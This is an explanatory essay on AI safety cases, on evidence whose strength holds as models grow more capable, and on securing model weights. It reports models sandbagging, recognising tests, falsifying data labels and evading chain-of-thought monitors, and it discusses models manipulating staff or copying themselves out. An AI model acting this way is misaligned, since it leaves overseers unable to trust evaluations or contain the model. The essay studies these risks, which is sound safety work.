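# Safety evidence that does not weaken as AI models become more capable

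## How the safety of a frontier model is argued, and why the usual evidence weakens

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell as chatbots and coding agents. Before a company releases one or uses it internally, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from tests. Testers try to get the model to do something dangerous and record that it fails, or they attack the restrictions around it and record that the restrictions hold. These results may not apply to a more capable model, and sometimes the test itself stops working. That raises the question of which safety evidence, if any, remains valid as models improve.

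### What a safety case contains

Researchers usually argue that a frontier model is safe by means of a safety case, a format borrowed from older industries. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), sectors such as energy and transport once judged safety by checking a design against fixed rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics of safety cases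 think they breed false confidence, and there is little hard evidence on how well they work.

A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence, and it holds only within a stated scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for a current model:

- **Claim:** the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- **Argument:** the model lacks a list of dangerous abilities, and without them it could not cause such an event.
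- **Evidence:** test results, the experts' reasons for choosing those abilities, and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release.
- **Scope:** the public reaches the model only through an online interface, and the case allows for one year of gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a set amount of further training.

If the model's capabilities exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new case. This expiry condition ties the whole case to a level of capability. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

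### Why won't the robber steal the diamond?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments using an analogy. Suppose a robber and a diamond are in the same city, and you have to convince someone that the robber will not steal the diamond.

In an **inability argument**, developers try to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways in which the model or its user might cause one. The team then designs safe stand-in tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful ones. If the model fails even after its developers have trained it on human demonstrations of the stand-in tasks, they conclude that it lacks the ability. They also need to show that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as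 inventive as the people and models it stands in for.

A **safeguard argument** is the claim that the model or its user cannot cause the harm under the restrictions in place, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. It has the same structure as the inability argument, except that the red team attacks the restrictions. It works only if nobody can steal the model and run it elsewhere.

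A third way to argue that a model is safe is to claim that it would not cause the harm even if it could. This is a **propensity argument** (Clymer and colleagues call it "trustworthiness"). The evidence is the model's behaviour in a wide range of test situations, together with an argument that it will keep behaving that way in use. This inference can fail because conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, or because some rare input that no tester tried may set off catastrophic behaviour.

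Their fourth category is **deference**. The head of the security firm says the diamond is safe, and you take her word for it. For AI, this means relying on the judgement of an AI adviser at least as credible as a human expert. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four categories in order, from inability to deference, as models grow more powerful.

### What a more capable model does to each argument

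The inability argument fails once a model starts passing tests of dangerous abilities. In 2024 AISI could still write that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Buhl and colleagues argue that if progress continues, models will cross the thresholds for dangerous abilities, and safety cases will have to show that neither people nor the model itself will use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. They add that the methods for showing this are immature, and that the stakes will be higher by the time anyone needs them. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as scaling poorly to very powerful systems. They argue that a system useful enough to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet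 at a profit.

Tests of ability also assume that the model is trying, but a capable model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on demonstrations is meant to bring out whatever it can do, but Clymer and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced system might resist that training too. Failing a test is therefore good evidence that a weak model lacks the ability, but this evidence weakens as models become more capable, even before they start to pass.

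In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider a model that works inside an AI company and tries to talk employees into helping it escape. They write that inability and safeguard arguments both "rely on the system's capabilities lying below some threshold", and they expect both to fail eventually for sufficiently advanced systems.

An argument from inability fails once the model has the dangerous ability. An argument from safeguards also has a capability threshold, but it is less obvious and comes from how developers measure a safeguard's strength. In the procedure that Dassanayake and colleagues adapt, a red team trains a substitute model to attack, runs it in a simulated workplace with the safeguards on, and counts how often it succeeds. That success rate is an upper bound on the real risk only if the red team's attacks are at least as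 good as any the real model could devise, which becomes hard to defend once the model is about as able as a human expert. Evaluators can add a safety margin by giving the red team inside knowledge of the safeguards or by testing with some defences removed, but the argument still holds only if the model is no better than the people testing it.

Dassanayake and colleagues argue this for manipulation but do not prove it for safeguards in general. Their reasoning applies wherever people learn how strong a restriction is by attacking it and failing. If someone could learn its strength in another way, the reasoning would not apply, or would need a further step.

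A propensity argument concerns what a model would do, granting that it could do harm. The claim does not require the model to be weak, but the usual evidence for it requires the model to be unable to recognise a test. A standard test is the honeypot, a staged situation that gives the model both an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. A honeypot for manipulation might include a fictitious employee with access to secret files. If the model can tell that the employee is fictitious, it may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Dassanayake and colleagues see the same flaw in training records, since a model that can tell it is in training can hide the behaviour that training would remove. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could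 go undetected before release.

Deference inherits the problem. Before anyone can take an AI adviser's word, they need a propensity argument for the adviser.

### Measured signs

Measurements from 2026 make it hard to assume that models will stop improving before they become dangerous. If they did stop, none of this would matter much, and AISI listed that possibility in 2024 as an argument against working on safety cases for stronger models so early.

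The clearest examples come from cyber-attack tests. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

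These networks were easy targets. They had no live defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Later results partly address this question. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the offensive security testing firm Irregular, used challenges drawn from real systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, places Astra at the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

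OpenAI can therefore no longer make an inability argument for its own model on serious cyber-attacks. The safeguard argument is weaker too, because the skills a model uses to move through a target's network also help it get out of a sandbox, a computing environment built to keep the programs inside it from affecting anything outside. This risk is no longer hypothetical, since AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

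Models' awareness of being tested has also risen. To forecast how Astra would behave, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each regenerate that turn while another model simulated the tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for deception and sabotage in six staged environments and found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

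Apollo saw very little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI has a partial answer from its own simulation. When it excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion can remove only the cases in which a model put its suspicion into words.

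That limitation matters more than it used to because Astra's words are a less reliable guide to its intentions. Current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use automated monitors to check it for bad intentions. OpenAI found that this monitoring works substantially less well on Astra than on earlier models. When Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought is less likely to contain evidence of it. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. When testers instructed it to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, it could do so undetected. Astra also has more control over what its reasoning shows. It scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, up from 16.1% for Sol, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

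OpenAI notes that most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It is also unclear what caused the increase in control. Astra uses a new design, the looped Transformer, and Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design does not explain the increase. It finds that control increased along with Astra's ability to do much harder tasks without writing down any reasoning. If that link is causal, reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable, and a different architecture would not prevent this.

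OpenAI responds by treating alignment, the model's own disposition, as the main protection for a release on this scale, and monitoring as an additional layer. This is a propensity argument, and some of its evidence comes from the source that has just deteriorated, because a monitor judging the models' chains of thought produced the flags in the coding simulation. Astra may well be better behaved than Sol, and the agreement of several tests is some evidence that it is. But the same flag count would be weaker evidence for Astra's successor, and weaker still for the model after that.

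## What it means for evidence not to depend on capability

Unlike OpenAI's flag counts, some evidence might not weaken at all as models improve, or might stay strong for years and then suddenly become worthless. To compare these kinds of evidence, we need to define what it means for the support they provide to depend on capability.

Evidence for a safety claim in a given setting is **capability-independent** if it supports the claim equally strongly for every model to which someone might apply it, regardless of the model's capability.

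One way to put a number on support is the likelihood ratio:

S(c) = P(evidence | claim true, c) / P(evidence | claim false, c)

The numerator is the probability of getting this evidence from a model of capability c if the claim is true, and the denominator is the same probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer should multiply their odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 50 turns even odds into 50 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

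This example uses invented numbers for a model that has passed a set of honeypots. A well-behaved model would almost always pass, so the numerator of S is about 1. The same test record gives different values of S depending on how often a badly behaved model would pass. If a weak one would pass only 2% of the time, S is about 50. If a more capable one recognises enough of the tests to pass half the time, S is about 2. If it always recognises them, S is about 1 and passing is no evidence that the model is well behaved.

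Here c has to stand for whatever ability bears on the claim, such as skill at recognising tests, because capability is not really a single number. S(c) leaves out the reviewer's prior odds, which may get worse as models improve, so the risk can rise even if the evidence does not weaken.

The table below gives invented values of S(c) for four kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
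|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-independent | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Valid up to a limit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Falling | 50 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Renewed for each model | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Each figure in the bottom row comes from fresh work on a new model. Without that work, the original results would have weakened as the falling evidence did.

A reviewer deciding about a model at c = 1 should prefer the evidence that weakens with capability, because at that point it is stronger than the capability-independent evidence. The advantage of capability-independent evidence is that reviewers can use it without knowing how capable the model is. Evidence valid only up to a limit is easy to mistake for capability-independent evidence, because the strength of both stays constant until c passes 3. Reviewers therefore can't use a long record of success to distinguish the two, and have to examine why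 the evidence supports the claim.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, from cryptography, is a clear example of support that does not depend on the adversary. It encrypts a message of n bits (zeros and ones) with a random key of the same length, which can be generated by tossing a coin n times. The sender adds the key to the message bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and transmits the result, called the ciphertext. The recipient adds the same key to the ciphertext to recover the message.

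Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the ciphertext. For every possible message of n bits, exactly one key would have produced that ciphertext, and each key had the same 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being chosen. The ciphertext was therefore equally likely whatever the message was, so seeing it doesn't change the eavesdropper's odds between any two messages. A computer of unlimited speed could try every key, but this would only produce a list of all the n-bit messages, with nothing in the ciphertext to favor one over another.

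Claude Shannon (1945), a mathematician at Bell Labs, asked in a secret memorandum whether a codebreaker with unlimited time could solve a cipher. According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he proved in the version published in 1949 that every theoretically unbreakable cipher must meet the same requirements as the one-time pad.

Those requirements are hard to meet because the two parties need a secure way to share a key that is as long as everything they will ever want to send. Most people therefore use ciphers with short keys and accept a weaker standard, computational security. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, for some very large N. Nobody has proved such a bound for the ciphers in everyday use. The main evidence for their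 security is that able people have looked for a faster method and failed. A fast way to factor large numbers, for example, would break several common systems at once. A red team's failure to get past a model's safeguards is the same kind of evidence, and both are weaker against a cleverer attacker.

The one-time pad also has premises. The key must be random, as long as the message, secret, and used only once. If the sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can add the two ciphertexts to cancel out the key. This leaves the sum of the two messages, which a codebreaker can often separate because ordinary language is predictable. O'Neill's *Perfect Security and One-Time Pad* illustrates key reuse with Project Venona, in which American codebreakers read Soviet messages after the Soviets had issued some pages of key twice.

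Whether S(c) is flat therefore depends on the claim. The claim that the ciphertext alone reveals nothing about the message's content holds against an eavesdropper of any ability, provided the key met the requirements. The claim that nobody else will read the message can fail against a good enough spy, who can photograph the key.

### Vessels that cannot hold a chain reaction

A solution of enriched uranium sustains a chain reaction if enough of the neutrons from each splitting atom split other atoms. In a thin slab or a narrow cylinder, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the reaction dies out. Nuclear engineers say that a vessel with such a shape has favourable geometry.

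The alternative is to use an ordinary tank and install a radiation alarm, which sounds only once a reaction has begun. McLaughlin (1992), in *Process criticality accident likelihoods, consequences and emergency planning*, explains that the alarm is still worth having because people who run at once can avoid most of the dose from later bursts of radiation. In experiments with uranium solutions, these came at least several seconds after the first burst and were likely to be five or ten times weaker. The alarm does not protect anyone from the first burst. For stores of spent reactor fuel, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designs to rely on favourable geometry or fixed neutron absorbers where practicable. It also requires an alarm and a way to check that solid absorbers still work.

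Favourable geometry works through physics and doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. But it protects only the material inside the vessel. McLaughlin counted eight reported accidents in processing plants by 1992, and in all of them material had moved from vessels with favourable geometry into vessels without it. The same thing happened at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999. Workers poured uranium solution by hand into a wide mixing tank because it was easier to fill bottles from than the narrow columns that the plant's licence prescribed. The solution would have been far from critical in the columns. Radiation alarms sounded and the staff evacuated, but two of the three workers died.

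A 1997 accident at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk is more troubling because the solution was in the right vessels. The plant kept used etching solution in two flat tanks designed to be 100 mm thick. The tanks were approved only for uranium enriched to 36%, and nobody consulted the regulator when the plant switched to 90%. Over the years, a crust of uranium built up inside, and the walls bulged until they were as much as 132 mm apart. Design calculations had put the smallest dangerous quantity above 100 kg of uranium-235. The tanks went critical six times in just over a day with about 17 kg in them, though nobody received a significant dose.

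Uranium has no capabilities, so the nearest counterpart to c is how readily the material reacts. By that measure, the approval at Novosibirsk was evidence valid up to a limit, and the plant exceeded the limit without anyone there noticing. The argument also relied on the tanks being as thin as the drawings showed, which had once been true but no longer was.

None of these failures needed an adversary. When the danger comes from an AI model, the model might be able to cause such a failure itself, for example by persuading a technician to use the other tank.

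### What you don't have

In a 1977 lecture, Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI proposed that plants should remove hazards where they can before adding equipment to control them. The lecture was titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to Dennis Hendershot's article on the idea in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Engineers now call the approach inherently safer design.

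In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz traces systematic study of the idea to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, where a plant leaked hot cyclohexane under pressure. The plant held a great deal of cyclohexane because the process converted little on each pass and had to recycle most of it. Ten years later, a plant at Bhopal leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate that companies stored because it was convenient, not because it was essential. Many of them drastically cut their stocks afterwards.

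Kletz distinguishes inherent safety from passive protection, which works without being turned on. A water spray is active protection, since someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn is inherently safer because the plant then needs no fire protection for it.

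The argument still depends on you really not having the thing. The Novosibirsk plant had kilograms of uranium that its managers did not know about, because the deposits were too small to show up in an annual inventory that treated the whole building as one area. Even if the material is absent now, someone can bring it back or the process can make it.

In CEP, Hendershot asks whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or only passive. He thinks the label is unimportant, and it makes no difference to S(c). If the highest pressure the reaction can reach is below the vessel's rating, evidence valid up to that rating is as good as evidence with no limit. An engineer can often work out the highest pressure from the chemistry, but there is no agreed upper limit on AI capability to use in the same way.

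### Looking for the hidden inability premise

These cases suggest testing a safety argument by listing its premises and asking whether a sufficiently capable model could make any of them false. A premise that fails this test is true only if the model cannot do some particular thing. If nobody has stated that assumption, it is a **hidden inability premise**. The sentence that relies on it may not mention the model. For example, if a sufficiently capable model could steal a key, "The key is secret" relies on the model failing to do so.

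Some arguments, such as safeguard arguments, state their inability premise openly. Unlearning, one of the methods that Clymer and colleagues assess, is a harder case and a close relative of Kletz's idea. Developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as facts about making biological weapons, by filtering its training data or by further training. They then keep checking that it has not learned the facts again, and if it has, they reset its memory or erase the knowledge once more. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

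1. The harm requires certain facts.
2. The developers have removed those facts from the model.
3. Their checks would reveal it if the model learned the facts again.
4. The model does not work the facts out, or get them from someone, and use them before the next check.

The fourth premise is an inability premise, at least if the model would use the facts given the chance. A model that knows enough chemistry and biology may be able to reconstruct the missing facts. Clymer and colleagues describe this danger when they discuss tests of ability, noting that a model that continues training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors might infer steps it had not known. The third premise also implicitly assumes an inability, because the check consists of training the model on related questions and answers, and a sandbagging model might resist that training.

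Evidence that assumes a model cannot do something can still be useful, but it is valid at best up to some level of capability. The developer has to say where that limit lies and how to tell when a model is approaching it. It is much safer to assume that a model cannot factor a 2,000-bit number than to assume that it cannot persuade a tired engineer to do something.

A weakness of the test is that people write the list, and a more capable model may find a route they left off. The claim that the list is complete is therefore true only if the model cannot think of more. The one-time pad avoids this problem for its narrow claim, because the proof covers every way of analysing the ciphertext, including ways nobody has invented. A list of the ways out of a building has no such proof, so its completeness depends on what its writers thought of.

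### Strength and scope

It is easy to get a flat S(c) by narrowing the claim. The one-time pad hides the content of a message perfectly, but O'Neill notes that it is malleable. If an enemy intercepts the ciphertext and flips a bit, the same bit flips in the decrypted message. An enemy who knows which bit distinguishes "attack" from "wait" can therefore reverse the order without reading it. The proof of secrecy is still correct, but it does not cover tampering.

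Chemical engineers have the same difficulty. Hendershot insists that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, or perhaps several, and that any change to reduce one hazard will affect others. Some hazards cannot be removed because the product's usefulness depends on them, as petrol's does on its ability to burn.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model could cause a catastrophe by three separate routes, with chances of 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, or about 1% in total. A barrier that completely blocks the least likely route, however capable the model, leaves a risk of 0.9%. A flawed safeguard that halves the chance of the most likely route leaves 0.7%. The flawed safeguard reduces the risk more for now, but a stronger model may get past it, while the barrier will still work. A safety case therefore needs to record both how well a piece of evidence holds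 up as models become more capable and how much of the harm it covers.

Even where unlearning works, it can leave a model with ways to evade restrictions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that many of these require no particular facts. A model might persuade people to help it, for example, and training away its ability to persuade might damage its general reasoning.

### The scalability ratings

Clymer and colleagues have their own measure of how well safety arguments survive progress, which they call scalability. They rate sixteen arguments on it, and also on practicality (how soon anyone could make the argument) and maximum strength (how much confidence it could give at best). Scalability has three grades:

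- **Weak:** the argument works only for systems below the moderate grade.
- **Moderate:** it works for systems that automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one or more of the ten largest economies.
- **Strong:** it works for systems that are collectively superhuman, in the sense that people cannot consistently and reliably evaluate what they produce. One example is a system that turns out thousands of pages of specialised research a day.

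Their ratings for tests of ability and for five kinds of safeguard are as follows.

| Argument | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Strong | Weak |
| Isolation | Strong | Weak in one line, moderate in another |
| Monitoring by other models | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Written-out reasoning | Strong | Moderate |
| Interpretability | Strong | Strong |
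| Unlearning | Moderate in one line, weak to moderate in another | Strong |

The four researchers made these judgements in March 2024 without measuring anything. The rating for written-out reasoning has already become harder to support, because it depends on an inability premise, that models struggle to do difficult and dangerous things without writing down a plan. Astra struggles with this less than its predecessor did.

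The ratings also depend on the claim. When the claim is that a model is not merely pretending to be well behaved, written-out reasoning drops to "weak to moderate" and interpretability drops to "moderate". This fits the definition of S(c), which has a value only for a specified claim.

Scalability and S(c) otherwise differ. The scalability scale measures how useful a system an argument can cover, which can be limited even when the evidence does not weaken with capability. Isolation scores badly because most cognitive work requires contact with the world, so an isolated system could not do half of it. That reason supports the "weak" label, and "moderate" looks like a slip. But it doesn't imply that isolation would contain a stronger model less securely, so isolation could have a flat S(c) and still be rated weak.

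Clymer and colleagues rate unlearning as strong because some strategies are unlikely to work without specific facts, however capable the system is. Their example is a cyber-attack that requires knowing the server's operating system. But a capable intruder would try to find that out by probing the server, so an argument can get the top rating even though it assumes the system can't find the missing facts.

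The grades are also coarse. Each one records the most capable systems for which an argument keeps at least moderate strength, or its maximum strength if that is lower. An argument could weaken from strong to moderate as systems become superhuman and still get the top grade.

The rating for formal proofs about a model's behaviour comes closest to a statement about S(c). Clymer and colleagues rate these proofs strong because formal arguments "are not clearly dependent on the capabilities of AI systems". But they rate the proofs weak on practicality because they know of no provable property that would complete the case that a model is safe.

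## Security of model weights

Nobody has a formal proof that a frontier model will behave well, but companies that keep their models private already try to stop people from copying them. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. As long as nobody takes a copy, the developer can enforce those restrictions, monitor how people use the model, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The strength of a data centre's locks also seems not to depend on how capable the model inside is, so weight security is an obvious candidate for safety evidence that does not weaken as models become more capable.

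### Which arguments need it

Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for propensity arguments as well as safeguard arguments. A propensity argument claims that a model would not cause harm even when it could. One reason this requires secure weights is that the model's good behaviour comes partly from training, and a thief can train it again. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) warns that whoever steals a model can remove the safety training it received before release. The developer's test results would then no longer apply to the thief's version.

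Inability arguments depend least on weight security, since they concern a model with no restrictions. But a model that is harmless at release may become dangerous once someone finds a better way to prompt it or builds better software around it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for such advances and withdraw the model in time, but this works only if there are no copies elsewhere. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

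Stealing a model is also much cheaper than making one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These include ordinary hacking, such as cracking passwords, as well as bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired and armed break-ins. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level adds measures to the one below.

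| Level | Attacker | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
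| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, eight independent layers |

RAND defines a system at any of its first four security levels as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products. This is a problem for companies that sell access to their models online, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could run a model for users at SL5.

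The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

A lack of detected thefts can't settle this disagreement. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clumsy thief would go unnoticed for a year 20% of the time and a skilled state 90% of the time. A year with no sign of theft is then 5 times as likely if no clumsy thief has the weights as if one does, but only about 1.1 times as likely if no skilled state has them as if one does.

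### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data centres and government, published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard addresses attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public and spend years on the task, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. Its main user would be a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage.

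The company would train its models and use them internally on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network could span several sites, but every link between them would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where programs can read the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Staff would have to carry data too large to send under this limit between enclaves on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

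The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Staff are vetted in five tiers, and only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, always in groups of at least two. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but they don't know whether it is strong enough without the government's involvement.

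The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and it wants them to have that ability by 2028 or 2029. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with built-in protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the protection might arrive after the models that need it.

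### Promises and practice

Several developers have published frameworks that tie security to what their models can do. According to Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to specific measures to secure weights once its models could survive and copy themselves on the internet. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies often named the kinds of attackers a model should be protected from, much as RAND's own security levels do, but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them.

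In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Measures against theft were only one of many things the researchers looked for. But they found much of the wording too vague to show what a company would do, or whether it had kept its word. Companies often promised to develop protections later, or used phrases such as "may consider", and some weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear reason. The researchers also caution that a company's practices may not match its framework.

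There is little information about actual practice, and most of it is old. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that no company meets SL3. The paper went online in July 2025, but it is dated September 2024 and gives no source for the claim. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said she thought most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some others much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression, since no company states its level publicly.

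Companies may have improved a lot since then, but there are signs that the higher levels were still some way off in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked the remaining work in AI security with help from more than 20 experts. Its top ten items included confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to shield data while a program is working on it, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. RAND had listed confidential computing among its measures for SL4. Four contributors disclosed ties to companies that could profit from the recommendations, so they have some reason to emphasise what is missing. Still, few developers could credibly claim today that they could keep their weights from a state that made getting them a top priority.

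### Attackers have models too

If a model has no access to the systems that hold its weights, making it more capable does not directly weaken those systems. But people outside the company are also trying to get in, and they can use other models to help.

Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyber-attacks. In May 2025, Thiergart described the use of OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel as a new milestone. Astra is now rated "Critical" partly because it can find such flaws.

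Each security level pairs a kind of attacker with a list of measures, based on what RAND's experts thought those attackers could do in 2024. RAND identified eight kinds of attack that were probably feasible only for states, and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. If a strong AI model enables a criminal gang to carry out one of these eight, a company that has implemented every SL3 measure on the 2024 list may no longer be secure against criminals. A security level is therefore valid evidence only up to some limit on the attacker's capability.

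The attacker's capability is also correlated with the guarded model's. Rival companies' best models tend to improve at about the same time, so when a developer has a more capable model to protect, attackers can probably get help from more capable models too. S(c) would then fall as c rises, even if the guarded model did nothing. Defenders can use better models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first, but they have to do so again for each generation, so this is renewed evidence.

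Attackers also have more reason to steal a more capable model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes this point about states and other powerful attackers, and concludes that security has to keep up with their interest. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, but theft becomes more likely as the number of operations grows. If each has a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), one attempt a year gives a 5% annual risk of theft, while ten independent attempts give about 40%, even if the defences and the attackers' skills stay the same. A state that expected its future to depend on the weights might also spend far more than the $1 billion that the SL5 draft allows for.

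Some protections depend less on the attacker's skill. Keeping fewer copies of the weights applies Kletz's principle that what you don't have can't leak. An air gap rules out many attacks at once, though RAND lists ways to cross one. As these measures make hacking harder, attackers have more reason to target the staff.

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or infeasible. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of giving in to a bribe or threat or falling for a trick, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is 63% with 1,000 people and 2% with 20. But if attackers become better at deceiving people and the chance per person rises to 1%, the risk with 20 people rises to 18%. Requiring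 two people to approve an action lowers the risk, because the attacker has to win over or fool both of them.

### When the model works on its own security

The premise that the guarded model has no access to the systems protecting it is hardest to maintain where SL5 is most needed, at companies that want their best models to automate AI research. In the draft, the protected models design experiments and run them on the SL5 network, inside confined machines separate from the weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues also expect models to take on critical security engineering, in which case a model might help build the defences around its own weights.

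The draft counts misaligned models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. It contains no measures specific to this threat, though later versions are expected to address it. It argues that the defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against a misaligned model.

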